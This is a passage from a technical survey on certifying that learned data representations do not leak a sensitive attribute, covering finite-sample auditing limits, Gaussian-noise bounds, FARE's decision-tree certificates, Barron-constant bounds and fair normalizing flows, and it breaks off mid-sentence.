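A flat learning curve is weak evidence that an auditor has found all the differences between the groups. Suppose 90% of people are in 100 cells where the groups are equally common, and the other 10% are spread over a billion cells that each contain only one group. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.1. An auditor would score close to chance with either 1,000 or a million labelled people, because even the larger sample would cover only about one in 10,000 of the rare cells.

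### Estimates of mutual information

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on a different kind of bound: a lower bound on mutual information that is valid with 99% probability for every distribution. When computed from N samples, with N at least 50, such a bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 96%. For 100,000 samples, this is about 28 in natural-log units, which rules out a guarantee that two variables share hundreds of bits.

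The theorem is almost irrelevant to audits for a binary attribute. Z can contain at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information about S, which is too little for the limit to matter. A certificate also needs an upper bound on leakage, and the theorem concerns lower bounds.

The comparison of populations A and B does apply to upper bounds. I(Z;S) is zero in A and about 0.69 in B, so a procedure that returns a valid upper bound for every distribution must also return about 0.69 in nearly every sample from A.

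An auditor's log loss on new people is easy to measure but, like its advantage, gives only a lower bound on leakage. McAllester and Stratos show that the margin of error for such a loss shrinks with the square root of the sample size, provided the loss has a maximum. To put an upper bound on leakage, a producer would need a lower bound on H(S | Z). They compare lower bounds on entropy to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", and this one would mean that no model could ever predict S from Z with a log loss below the bound.

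### Patterns that help an auditor, and patterns that don't

In real representations, however, people with similar data usually get similar embeddings, so an auditor can learn about a cell from its neighbours. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) measured how much this helps when estimating how well an attacker could guess a system's secret input from its output.

One method guesses the secret that appeared most often with each output, and guesses the most common secret overall for outputs it hasn't seen. Another guesses the secret that produced the nearest output in the sample. In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, where nearby outputs usually came from the same secret, counting needed 35,016 examples to converge and nearest neighbours needed 333. On check-in locations from San Francisco that a privacy mechanism had blurred with noise, neither method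 converged, but a version that takes a vote among several neighbours converged with 19,948 examples.

In another constructed system, neighbouring outputs always came from different secrets. Counting needed 22,908 examples, nearest neighbours 29,863 and the vote among several neighbours 62,325. An encoder that trains against an auditor may drift towards patterns like this one, because an auditor relying on neighbours will miss them.

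All of these methods approach the optimal score as the sample grows, at least when the number of outputs is finite. But Cherubin and colleagues emphasize that no estimator has guaranteed performance on a finite sample. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which all learning methods do equally well on outputs missing from the sample, averaged over all possible distributions. They advise running several estimators and using the one that converges fastest. In the simulations they could check convergence against the true answer, which a producer auditing a real encoder doesn't have.

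Estimating the lowest possible error can take many labelled samples, even on simulated data with far fewer features than the hundreds in a typical embedding. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation* (2025) tested estimators on such data and reports that getting the 95% range below 5% took at least 1,000 samples per class, and 2,500 with only four features.

Regular patterns are therefore a good reason to expect an auditor to do well, but a producer who wants a certificate must justify assuming that the patterns are regular.

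### Data consumers have finite samples too

The optimal auditor may seem too demanding a standard, because data consumers also have to learn from finite samples. In the example with a million cells, an attacker with 100,000 labelled people can't expect an advantage above 0.095 either. If the producer's auditor has as many labelled people as any attacker and uses them equally well, its score is a fair estimate of what such an attacker would achieve. Relying on this estimate is sensible in the limited case where the attacker has to learn to predict S from examples and the producer knows roughly how many examples are available.

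But a producer rarely knows that. With three million labelled people, the expected advantage in the same example rises to 0.95. If the encoder is public, anyone who holds labelled raw data can create more training pairs. Recipients can pool their data or keep the representations until they have more. Some may also know enough about the encoder to predict S without learning the pattern from scratch.

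The argument is weaker still for fairness, because a classifier can produce a gap between groups without learning S. Suppose everyone in a cell has the same task label Y, and Y matches S in 80% of the million cells. A consumer has three million people labelled with Y and none labelled with S. The consumer's classifier g outputs Y in cells that appear in this data and guesses in the rest. The data cover the cells of 95% of new people, so g gives positive decisions to about 78.5% of group 1 and 21.5% of group 0. The gap is 0.57, six times the advantage of an auditor with 100,000 people labelled with S.

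A hospital could have this imbalance in labels if every record includes a diagnosis but only some include the sensitive attribute. The erased biographies may have had the same problem, since the predicted professions revealed more about gender than the auditor trained on gender labels had found.

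## Which encoders can be certified from a finite sample?

The failures with a million cells happened because the encoder gave most people a representation that no labelled person shared. A producer can rule this out by choosing an encoder that adds random noise to every representation, so that different people's representations overlap, or one that has only a few possible outputs, so that each appears many times in a sample.

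Both restrictions limit the chi-squared mutual information between X and Z, and Gitiaux and Rangwala proved that such a limit is enough for an auditor to succeed. Their Theorem 2.2 is the counterpart of the impossibility result. With n₀ and n₁ labelled people in the two groups, there is a way of building an auditor hₙ that satisfies, for every distribution,

$$E\big|Adv(h^*) - Adv(h_n)\big| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{I_0}{n_0}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{I_1}{n_1}}$$

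where I₀ and I₁ are the chi-squared information among the people in each group. The auditor estimates each group's distribution of Z from the sample and predicts the group in which the observed representation has the higher estimated probability. It makes a worse choice than the optimal auditor only where the estimation error exceeds the real difference between the groups, so its shortfall can't be larger than the total estimation error.

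A deterministic encoder with K cells has a chi-squared information of at most K − 1. With 10,000 people per group, the bound is therefore 0.04 times the square root of K − 1. The bound is about 0.06 for three cells and 0.4 for 101 cells, and it becomes uninformative at 626 cells, where it reaches 1.

### How noise limits the information

Let f(X) be the encoder's output before any noise, and suppose that its length (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates) never exceeds R. The producer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate and releases the result:

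$$Z = f(X) + \text{noise}$$

With noise, each person's Z has a Gaussian distribution centered at f(X), so any two people's distributions overlap. Without noise, they would overlap only if the two people had the same output. If two people's noise-free outputs are a distance d apart, the chi-squared divergence between their distributions is exp(d²/σ²) − 1. Outputs are at most 2R apart, so the divergence is at most exp(4R²/σ²) − 1.

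The population's distribution of Z is an average of these individual distributions. The divergence of one person's distribution from that average is at most the average of its divergences from the individual distributions, so the same number bounds the chi-squared information, which is finite for every population, even if X can take infinitely many values.

Gitiaux and Rangwala's auditor, which they call a plug-in auditor, uses the fact that the producer knows both f and σ:

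1. Compute the noise-free output f(x) for every labelled person.
2. Centre a Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each of these points, and average the Gaussians within each group. This gives an estimate of each group's density.
3. For a new representation z, predict the group with the higher estimated density at z.

Each labelled person therefore tells the auditor about a whole region of possible representations and not just one point. Theorem 3.1 bounds the auditor's shortfall:

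$$E\big[Adv(h^*) - Adv(h_n)\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right)$$

The published proof has a slip, and the exponent in its last line differs from the one in the theorem. The bound on the auditor is still correct. It follows directly from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with a single Gaussian centred at zero as the reference, and this argument also removes the leading factor of 2.

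Everything depends on the ratio R/σ. The table uses the bound as stated, with 10,000 people per group.

| R/σ | Bound on the auditor's average shortfall | Highest balanced accuracy on any two-class task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.999 |

At a ratio of 3 the bound is vacuous. Bringing it back down to 0.066 would take about 30 million labelled people per group.

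The last column shows how much the noise limits prediction. At a ratio of 1, two people's noise-free outputs are at most two standard deviations apart, so even the best rule for telling the two Gaussians apart is right at most 84% of the time. Two classes made up of many people can't be easier to separate than the most distant pair of people. The same limit therefore applies to predictions of both S and Y. A pneumothorax detector trained on Z could not have a balanced accuracy above 0.84, even if the original X-rays showed every collapsed lung perfectly.

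The same argument gives a crude certificate that needs no labelled people. No classifier's gap can exceed 0.68 at a ratio of 1, or 0.08 at a ratio of 0.1. But at a ratio of 0.1, balanced accuracy on any task cannot exceed 0.54.

The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the theorem, but it matters because it affects R. If a representation has 300 coordinates and each is about as large as the noise, its length is about 17 times σ, and the bound is extremely large. For the length to equal σ, the typical coordinate would have to be about 6% of σ.

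The theorem also assumes that a recipient gets one noisy copy per person. Averaging nine copies with fresh noise cuts the noise to a third and raises the ratio from 1 to 3. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) addresses a similar problem in systems that release one output after another. Noise chosen for an attacker who has seen nothing becomes too weak as the attacker learns from each release. The paper uses a related guarantee, PAC privacy, in which the producer adds enough noise to limit the mutual information I between a secret and the release. An attacker's success rate then exceeds that of the best prior guess by at most the square root of I/2. But the producer calibrates the noise to a given input distribution, so the guarantee is not distribution-free.

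### Noise in practice

Gitiaux and Rangwala treated σ as a setting to tune. They looked for a value at which the plug-in auditor's score was similar on training and test data, and did not derive σ from the theorem. On the two synthetic datasets where adversarially trained encoders had done so badly, the smoothed encoders gave these medians over 100 runs:

| Data | Reconstruction error | Gap found by the plug-in auditor | Gap found by the later classifier |
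|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Roll | 1.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| DSprites | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The two gaps differ by 0.05 and 0.06, much less than the 0.33 to 0.76 for the adversarial encoders. But the later classifier still found a larger gap than the auditor on both datasets, so a producer who reported the auditor's 0.08 or 0.14 as an upper bound would have been wrong. The auditor's score can serve as a certificate only with the theorem's margin added.

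On Swiss Roll, reconstruction was far more accurate without the noise, so the noise destroyed a lot of information. On DSprites, the error was 0.01 with or without noise.

In other runs, Gitiaux and Rangwala increased the noise gradually. Once σ² was above 0.1 on Swiss Roll, the plug-in auditor's estimate was at least as large as the gap of every later classifier they built. They saw the same pattern on a census dataset of 49,000 people and a health dataset of 220,000. The auditor underestimated the gap when there was little noise, but with enough noise its estimate was at least as large as the gap of every classifier they tried. On the census data, classifiers predicted income less well from the smoothed encoder's output than from the adversarial encoders' output where the gap was small, and better where it was large.

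These encoders were trained with the noise in place, so they could learn outputs that stayed useful despite it. Adding noise to the output of an existing encoder is easier, but recent tests have been discouraging. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) added Gaussian noise to embeddings of brain-wave recordings and tried to predict whether the person was asleep or awake. At the highest noise level in the comparison, an ordinary auditor still had a balanced accuracy of 0.799. An auditor that was given the noise level, and put less weight on the coordinates dominated by noise, reached 0.817. High noise protected identity much better than sleep state, making it hard to match embeddings to known people.

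For text, researchers have mostly tested noise against attackers who try to recover the input itself. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reconstructed texts from their embeddings. Small amounts of noise had little effect on the attack, and the amount that stopped it also made the embeddings unusable for search. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested 1,536 combinations of Gaussian noise and language-model states against attackers who tried to pick out the original from a large set of candidates. No combination kept the model's top prediction the same at least half the time while holding the best attacker to a success rate of 50% or less. When the noise was confined to a few directions in one model, an attacker who knew this removed it and succeeded every time.

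Identifying an input is a different task from predicting a binary attribute, but the results are consistent with the table above, where the ratios that preserve a useful signal give poor bounds.

### A decision tree as an encoder

FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders), the method of Jovanović and colleagues, limits the encoder to a small set of outputs. The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their data, such as whether they are older than 24. Everyone in the same leaf gets the same representation, so the leaves are the cells.

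An ordinary classification tree chooses questions that make each leaf as uniform as possible in Y. It measures this by the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in the leaf with Y = 1. The impurity is 0 if everyone has the same label and 0.5 if the leaf is evenly split. FARE adds a second term that rewards leaves in which the two groups are mixed:

$$(1-\gamma)\,Gini_Y + \gamma\,(0.5 - Gini_S)$$

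The tree-building algorithm chooses questions that make this quantity small, averaged over the new leaves and weighted by their size. As γ increases from 0 to 1, the weight shifts from predicting Y to hiding S.

FARE represents each leaf by the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one. The choice of values doesn't affect the certificate, because a recipient can learn only which leaf a person is in. In one example, a tree with six leaves predicted whether Americans earn more than $50,000 with 75.1% accuracy and a gap of 0.005. Always guessing the more common income class would have been 68% accurate. One leaf held people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

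### FARE's certificate, step by step

The certificate is an upper bound on the optimal auditor's balanced accuracy. For an encoder with k cells, Bayes' theorem turns the formula for that accuracy into

$$BA(h^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(z_i)\,\max\!\left(\frac{P(S=0 \mid z_i)}{2P(S=0)},\ \frac{P(S=1 \mid z_i)}{2P(S=1)}\right)$$

This contains three kinds of unknown quantity: the share of each group in the population, the share of each group in each cell, and the share of people in each cell. The producer bounds each with separate data.

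Take the three-cell encoder from earlier, whose total variation distance is 0.2, with groups of equal size. Suppose the producer has 30,000 labelled people, split equally into training, validation and test sets, and the proportions in each set happen to match the population exactly. Jovanović and colleagues allow a total error probability of 5%, divided into 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%.

1. **Bound the base rates.** In the training set, 5,000 of 10,000 people are in each group. A Clopper–Pearson interval is the range of true shares for which the observed count would not be too surprisingly high or low. It comes from the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for any sample size. With an error probability of 0.5%, each group's true share is at least 0.486, and 1/(2P(S=s)) is therefore at most 1.029.

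2. **Bound the group shares in each cell.** The producer computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each cell from the validation set, dividing the 4% equally among the cells. Multiplying the upper limit by 1.029 gives a ceiling for the cell's term in the sum.

| Cell | Validation people | Larger group's share | Upper limit | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.625 | 0.644 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 0.500 | 0.523 | 0.538 |
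| 3 | 3,000 | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.708 |

3. **Bound the weighted sum.** The producer gives each person in the test set the ceiling of that person's cell and takes the average, which is 0.639. To allow for sampling error, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin: the difference between the highest and lowest ceilings times √(ln(1/0.005)/20,000), or just under 0.003. The balanced accuracy of the optimal auditor is therefore at most 0.641.

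4. **Combine the steps.** The certificate is 2 × 0.641 − 1, or about 0.28. Each step fails with at most its own error probability, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.5% + 4% + 0.5% = 5%.

The producer can now state with 95% confidence that no downstream classifier has a gap above 0.28. The true maximum is 0.2, and nearly all of the 0.08 difference comes from the first two steps.

The certificate stays above zero even if Z reveals nothing. With the same three cells and both groups equally common in each, it would be about 0.07. It grows much larger with more cells, because each interval is then based on fewer people and more intervals have to hold at once. With 100 cells of 100 validation people each, the certificate would be about 0.38 even if every cell in the sample were split exactly evenly between the groups.

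The procedure needs separate data because the validation people must not have influenced the tree, and the test people must not have influenced the ceilings. The 95% confidence level also applies to only one encoder. A producer who trains 100 trees and releases the one with the lowest certificate is likely to pick one whose certificate is low partly by chance. The producer can correct for this by dividing the 5% error probability among the 100 trees or by computing the final certificate on new people.

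For an attribute with several values, the producer repeats the procedure for each pair of groups and divides the error probability among the pairs. For equalized odds, the producer runs it once among people with Y = 0 and once among people with Y = 1. Jovanović and colleagues computed equalized-odds certificates on health records and found that they loosened faster than demographic-parity certificates as accuracy rose.

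### Five requirements for a practical certificate

Jovanović and colleagues divide their definition of a practical certificate into five requirements. The table applies them to both restrictions.

| Requirement | Gaussian noise | Finite outputs (FARE) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds with high probability for the sample actually collected | No, the bound is an average over samples | Yes |
| Holds for a finite sample, not only in the limit | Yes | Yes |
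| Assumes nothing about the distribution of the data | Yes, if R is known | Yes |
| Covers every downstream classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a value below 1 on real data | Not demonstrated | Yes |

The first requirement matters because a producer has only one sample, and a small average shortfall across samples does not rule out a large shortfall in that one. For example, an average shortfall of 0.066 is compatible with a shortfall of 1 in one sample out of fifteen.

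The problem is fairly easy to fix here. Replacing one labelled person changes the total estimation error by at most 2/n, where n is the size of that person's group. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its average, then adds about 0.035 for 10,000 people per group and 95% confidence. At a ratio of 1, the shortfall would be at most 0.10. The certificate would be the auditor's measured advantage plus 0.10, plus the usual margin for error in measuring that advantage.

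Jovanović and colleagues also object that the noise bound depends on R, and that computing the largest output of a neural network is intractable (NP-hard). That is true of an arbitrary network, but a producer can avoid the computation by shrinking any output longer than a chosen R to length R before adding the noise, which guarantees the limit. No one has yet shown that an encoder with added noise is useful at a ratio low enough to give a good certificate.

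Even a distribution-free certificate requires that the labelled people be drawn independently from the population and that the data at deployment resemble the audit data. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015 and evaluated it on data from 2016, the results got somewhat worse.

### Testing FARE's certificate

The Heritage Health dataset contains records of 218,415 patients. S is whether the patient is over 60, and Y is based on an index of other illnesses. Jovanović and colleagues chose one FARE representation to test validity. A small neural network trained on it predicted Y with 79.3% accuracy and had a gap of 26.2%, below the certificate of 39.1%.

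They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, including logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and larger neural networks. Half predicted Y, and half predicted S to make the gap as large as possible. Some of those that predicted Y had larger gaps than the original network, and those that predicted S had even larger gaps, but none exceeded 39.1%.

This check could have exposed an invalid certificate, but passing it is weak evidence that the certificate is valid. With a finite set of cells, one can compute the largest gap in the test set exactly, without training classifiers, by finding which group is more common in each cell. The proof, which uses only standard inequalities, is a better reason to trust the certificate.

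The number of cells affects both how useful the representation is and how good the certificate can be. These are Jovanović and colleagues' results with settings that favour accuracy:

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The measured gap fell while the certificate more than doubled. Part of the increase is statistical slack, but part may be real, because the measured gap is for one classifier trained to predict Y, whereas the certificate covers a consumer who uses the extra cells to separate the groups. With settings that favour fairness (at least 1,000 training people in each leaf and half of the training data reserved for validation), 50 cells gave a certificate of 0.082 and an accuracy of 77.7%.

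Luo and colleagues, who aimed for specific limits on the gap, found FARE's certificates loose and often several times larger than the target.

### Tasks the producer did not expect

The reason to release a representation instead of predictions is that consumers can use it for new tasks. Jovanović and colleagues tested this on five tasks their encoders had not been trained for. Each task was to predict whether a patient had a particular group of conditions. For each one, they looked for the most accurate classifier with a measured gap of at most 0.20, and again with a gap of at most 0.05.

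*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) reports two baseline accuracies for four of these tasks on the same dataset, one from always guessing the more common answer and one from a classifier trained on the raw data. The table combines the two sets of results, with FARE's certificates in brackets. The names are the dataset's own codes.

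| Task | Constant guess | FARE, gap ≤ 0.05 | FARE, gap ≤ 0.20 | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUMENT | 71.4% | 72.1% (0.43) | 73.2% (0.72) | 81.4% |
| ARTHSPIN | 67.9% | 69.5% (0.12) | 74.4% (0.55) | 79.4% |
| METAB3 | 65.1% | 66.1% (0.12) | 69.8% (0.48) | 78.4% |
| MSC2a3 | 61.9% | 63.0% (0.12) | 67.4% (0.48) | 78.4% |

Where the certificate was 0.12, accuracy was only one or two percentage points above a constant guess, so the representations were hardly usable for these tasks. Accuracy was better where the certificates were between 0.48 and 0.72, but a producer can't offer much assurance with certificates that high. On the fifth task, FARE reached 79.3% accuracy with a certificate of 0.73.

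How FARE compares with encoders that have no certificate depends on how large a gap is allowed. When measured gaps of up to 0.20 were allowed, at least one of these encoders was more accurate than FARE on every task. With a limit of 0.05, FARE matched or beat all of them, and on one task it was the only method that got the gap that low.

Pouget and colleagues retested FARE and four other methods on census and health data. All did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the one used in training, and clearly worse on weakly related or unrelated tasks. On the health records, some classifiers for weakly related tasks had larger gaps than classifiers trained on the raw data. A certificate doesn't rule this out, because it limits how large the gap can be but doesn't guarantee that it is smaller than with the raw data.

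They point out that an encoder tested only on its training task can do well and still be useless for any unrelated task. A producer could replace the representation with one classifier's yes-or-no prediction and get the same accuracy and the same gap. Such an encoder has two cells and allows only four classifiers, so it is about as easy to certify as an encoder can be.

To keep more information, Pouget and colleagues built a version of FARE that groups similar people together instead of people with similar values of Y. This version did better on the unrelated tasks and worse on the closely related ones. But they let it use up to 12,800 cells, and above 200 cells it was generally impossible to compute a certificate.

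### Why copying the data does not help

More data should make the certificate tighter. To show by how much, Jovanović and colleagues repeated the Californian census data up to 32 times and ran the certification procedure on each enlarged dataset. The certificates improved considerably, but the researchers caution that each figure is valid only for the enlarged dataset, assuming it had been sampled directly, and not for the original problem.

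For example, suppose 7 of 10 people in a cell are in group 0. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true share runs from 0.35 to 0.93, so the true split could easily be even. If each record appears 32 times, the count becomes 224 of 320 and the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.75, which rules out an even split. But the producer has learned nothing new about the population. The interval narrows because the formula treats the copies as 310 more people, each drawn independently.

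The experiment does show how tight the certificate would be if a much larger sample had the same proportions. There is also some direct evidence that larger samples give tighter certificates. FARE's certificates were tighter on census data from the whole United States, with 1.4 million people in the training set, than on the Californian data, with 166,000, although the two populations differ.

A producer can make the same mistake without copying anything. If a hospital counts five scans of each patient as five people, the intervals will be too narrow, because scans of the same patient tend to fall in the same cell and have the same S. The hospital should count one scan per patient.

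### Certifying representations of images and text

FARE's procedure works for any encoder with a finite set of outputs. To demonstrate this, Jovanović and colleagues replaced the tree with k-means clustering, which groups similar people and represents each person by the centre of their cluster. The certificates were still valid, but both they and the measured gaps were much worse than with the tree, because k-means ignores S when it forms the clusters.

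The published tests of FARE, including those by Pouget and Luo and their colleagues, all use tables of census or health records. Decision trees suit tables better than images, because a single column such as education can be informative by itself and a single pixel rarely is. A neural network can also produce a finite set of outputs. In *Fair Representations by Compression* (2021), Gitiaux and Rangwala trained encoders that output a string of bits. A 7-bit string allows 128 cells, which may be few enough to certify, but a 20-bit string allows more than a million.

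*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, 2021) presents a method for images that certifies individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar treatment. This certificate does not limit how well an auditor can predict S.

A hospital could still apply FARE's procedure to X-rays by clustering its embeddings and releasing only each image's cluster number. The certificate would be valid, but loose if the attribute is rare. In the chest-tube data, about 7.4% of images show a tube. Suppose there are ten clusters of 1,000 validation images each, 10,000 more images for estimating the base rates, and tubes are equally common in every cluster. The certificate would be above 0.5 even though the clusters reveal nothing about tubes, compared with about 0.12 if half of the images showed a tube. This happens because the formula divides the group's share of each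 cluster by its share of the population, which turns a small error in estimating a rare group's share into a large one. Jovanović and colleagues saw only a small effect when one group made up 90% of a census sample of 49,053 people, so a hospital with more images or fewer clusters might do better, although fewer clusters would also give recipients less information about each image.

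## Can assumptions about the data or the auditor replace limits on the encoder?

Adding noise to an encoder or limiting it to a few outputs makes a finite-sample certificate possible, but both discard information that consumers may want. To keep a more flexible encoder, researchers have assumed that the optimal auditor varies smoothly with Z, that they know the distribution of the data, or that their trained auditor is as good as the optimal one. Some assumption is necessary, because no procedure can give an informative certificate for an unrestricted encoder and an unknown distribution. Each leads to valid theorems, but a sample of labelled people can't confirm that any of the assumptions holds.

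### A smooth optimal auditor

Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries*, asked when the failure of a limited auditor implies that every auditor would fail. Their limited auditor is a two-layer neural network, which has one hidden layer of k neurons, trained on n labelled people. They code S as −1 or 1, let the auditor output any number h(Z), and measure its squared error, (h(Z) − S)². The best possible output is

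$$\eta(z) = P(S=1 \mid Z=z) - P(S=-1 \mid Z=z)$$

If the groups are equal in size and Z reveals nothing about S, then η is zero everywhere and L*, the lowest average error that any function of Z can achieve, is 1. L* falls as Z reveals more about S, so the producer wants to show that L* is still high.

What the producer can try to measure is Lₖ,ₙ, the lowest average error that any network with k neurons achieves on the n people in the training sample. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

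$$L_{k,n} - L^* \le (2+DC)^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{(DC)^2}{k} + \frac{4DC}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here D is the largest distance between any two possible representations, and C is the Barron constant of η, explained below. Subtracting the right-hand side from Lₖ,ₙ gives a lower bound on L* that holds for auditors of any size with any amount of data.

The proof has three steps:

1. Some network with k neurons approximates η closely, so its error in the whole population is close to L*.
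2. By Hoeffding's inequality, that network's error on the sample is probably close to its error in the population.
3. The network that fits the sample best has an error at least as low as this one, so Lₖ,ₙ can't be far above L*.

The second step uses only one network, fixed before anyone sees the sample, so the theorem avoids the huge margins that come from covering every function of Z at once. For the same reason, overfitting does not invalidate the bound. It only weakens the guarantee by lowering the training error. In the extreme case, a network with at least 2n neurons can memorize every label, so Lₖ,ₙ is zero and the guarantee is empty.

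### The Barron constant

The Barron constant measures how hard η is to approximate with a neural network. If Z has q coordinates, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{q/2}}\int \lVert\omega\rVert\,|\hat\eta(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

where η̂ is the Fourier transform of η, which breaks the function into waves of different frequencies ω. The integral adds up the strength of the waves, weighted by frequency. A function that changes gradually has a small constant, and one that alternates rapidly has a large one. Barron proved in 1993 that k neurons are enough to approximate a function with an average error (the root mean square) of at most DC/√k.

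This is why the theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility result. If there are a million cells and a coin toss decides which group makes up 60% of each one, η jumps between −0.2 and 0.2 from cell to cell, so its Barron constant is enormous and the bound is useless.

The theorem also requires both groups to occupy the same bounded region and the ratio of their densities to vary smoothly. The disc and ring fail this condition because they do not overlap. Diaz and colleagues point out that a producer can always satisfy it by adding a little noise to Z and cutting off extreme values. This makes the Barron constant finite, but the producer still doesn't know how large it is, because calculating it requires η. A producer who knew η would already have the optimal auditor and wouldn't need the theorem.

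### The Gaussian experiment

Diaz and colleagues tested the bound in a case where they could calculate everything. The two groups are equal in size and have Gaussian data with opposite means. Z is a single number, a weighted sum of the data cut off at −3 and 3. Its mean is about μ in one group and about −μ in the other. Then η(z) = tanh(μz), and the Barron constant is exactly μ.

The experiments used 100,000 labelled examples, 1,000 neurons, a confidence level of 99% and values of μ from 0.01 to 0.1. They approximated the lowest training error by training more than 500 networks and keeping the best. The resulting lower bound on L* was between 89% and 97% of the measured error, which was very close to the true L*.

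Those percentages sound better than they are for a producer who cares about decisions. When the groups are equal in size, 1 − L* is the average of η², and the total variation distance is the average of |η|. It follows that

$$\Delta(g) \le d_{TV} \le \sqrt{1-L^*}$$

For μ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an L* of about 0.88, which allows a demographic parity gap of up to 0.34, but the largest real gap is 0.08. For μ = 0.01, the guarantee allows a gap of up to 0.17, but the largest real gap is 0.008.

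The example is also unusually easy because a single neuron of this kind can compute the optimal auditor, tanh(μz), exactly, so the other 999 aren't needed. For an embedding with 300 coordinates, each between −3 and 3, D rises from 6 to about 104. Even with the same Barron constant of 0.1 and the same numbers of people and neurons, the correction would be about 2.2, and because L* can't be above 1, the bound would guarantee nothing.

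A follow-up, *Lower Bounds for the Minimum Mean-Square Error via Neural Network-based Estimation* (2021), extends the approach to attributes that take any value in a bounded range and adds an estimator based on a special three-layer network. Its bounds still depend on a Barron constant.

### An auditor that gets stuck

The theorem is about the lowest training error that any network of the given size could achieve. A producer who trains a network learns only the error at which training stopped. If that error is above the minimum, subtracting the correction from it can give a "lower bound" that is higher than L*.

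Suppose L* is 0.5. The average of η² is then 0.5, and since |η| is at most 1, some classifier has a gap of at least 0.5. Suppose also that training gets stuck on a network that outputs zero for everyone, with a training error of 1. After subtracting a correction of 0.05, the producer would conclude that L* is at least 0.95 and that no gap exceeds 0.22. The theorem still holds, but the producer was wrong to use the stuck network's training error to bound L*.

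Diaz and colleagues state that they assume the auditor reaches the minimum, and that finding this minimum is NP-hard in general. They consider exhaustive training good enough in their example, which is reasonable because they could compare the result with the exact L*. A producer auditing a real encoder can't make that comparison. More training runs may reveal that an earlier run got stuck, but no number of failed runs shows that a better network doesn't exist. Relying on repeated training is risky, as shown by the neural auditors that scored at chance on a representation where a support vector machine was right 80% of the time.

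One version of the result avoids both problems. If Z has a finite number of cells, the auditor with the lowest training error outputs the average S of the sampled people in each cell. Diaz and colleagues prove that the correction is then 2√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), with no Barron constant and nothing to train. For the earlier three-cell encoder, with two groups known to be equal in size and 30,000 labelled people whose proportions match the population, this gives 95% confidence that no gap exceeds 0.29, close to the 0.28 from FARE's procedure. But with a million cells, hardly any of the 30,000 people share one, so the training error is close to zero and the guarantee rules out no gap, however large. This version therefore still needs a limit on the encoder.

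### Known densities

Another way to avoid the training problem is to calculate the optimal auditor directly, which requires the probability density of Z in each group. With an ordinary neural encoder, many inputs can map to the same z, and adding up their probabilities is intractable even if the distribution of X is known.

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, solve this with a separate encoder for each group, f₀ and f₁. Each is a normalizing flow, a neural network made of invertible steps, so a representation z can have come from only one input in each group. If p₀ and p₁ are the densities of X in the two groups, the density of Z in group s is

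$$\log P_s(z) = \log p_s\big(f_s^{-1}(z)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_s^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

The first term is the density of the original input, and the second corrects for how much the encoder stretches or compresses the space around it. Comparing P₀(z) with P₁(z) gives the optimal auditor's answer for any z.

The producer still has to estimate how often that auditor is right. This is much easier, because the auditor is fixed and the producer can draw artificial people from p₀ and p₁. About 87,000 draws per group are enough to estimate the total variation distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

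Invertible encoders can hide S when each group has its own. Balunović and colleagues give an example in which X is a point in the plane. Group 0 forms two clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 forms two around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The task label Y is 1 if the two coordinates have the same sign. Leaving group 0 alone and reversing both signs for group 1 puts the groups exactly on top of each other, so Z contains no information about S. The sign of the first coordinate of Z still predicts Y almost perfectly, and anyone who knows a person's S can recover X from Z. Because the choice of encoder depends on S, the producer must know S for every person whose data it encodes, which LEACE, for example, doesn't require.

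For data with a finite number of possible values, the producer gets the best invertible encoding by sorting the values by probability within each group and pairing them in order. In the three-cell example, the sorted probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in group 1. Relabelling group 1's cells to match group 0's order reduces the total variation distance from 0.2 to 0.1. Pairing values this way may also give people with different task labels the same representation, so Balunović and colleagues offer a variant that pairs values only if they have the same predicted label.

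### When the densities are only estimates

In practice, nobody hands the producer p₀ and p₁. Balunović and colleagues estimated them from data in all their experiments with real datasets, and proved how errors in the estimates affect the guarantee. If each estimated density is within a total variation distance of ε/2 of the true one, then

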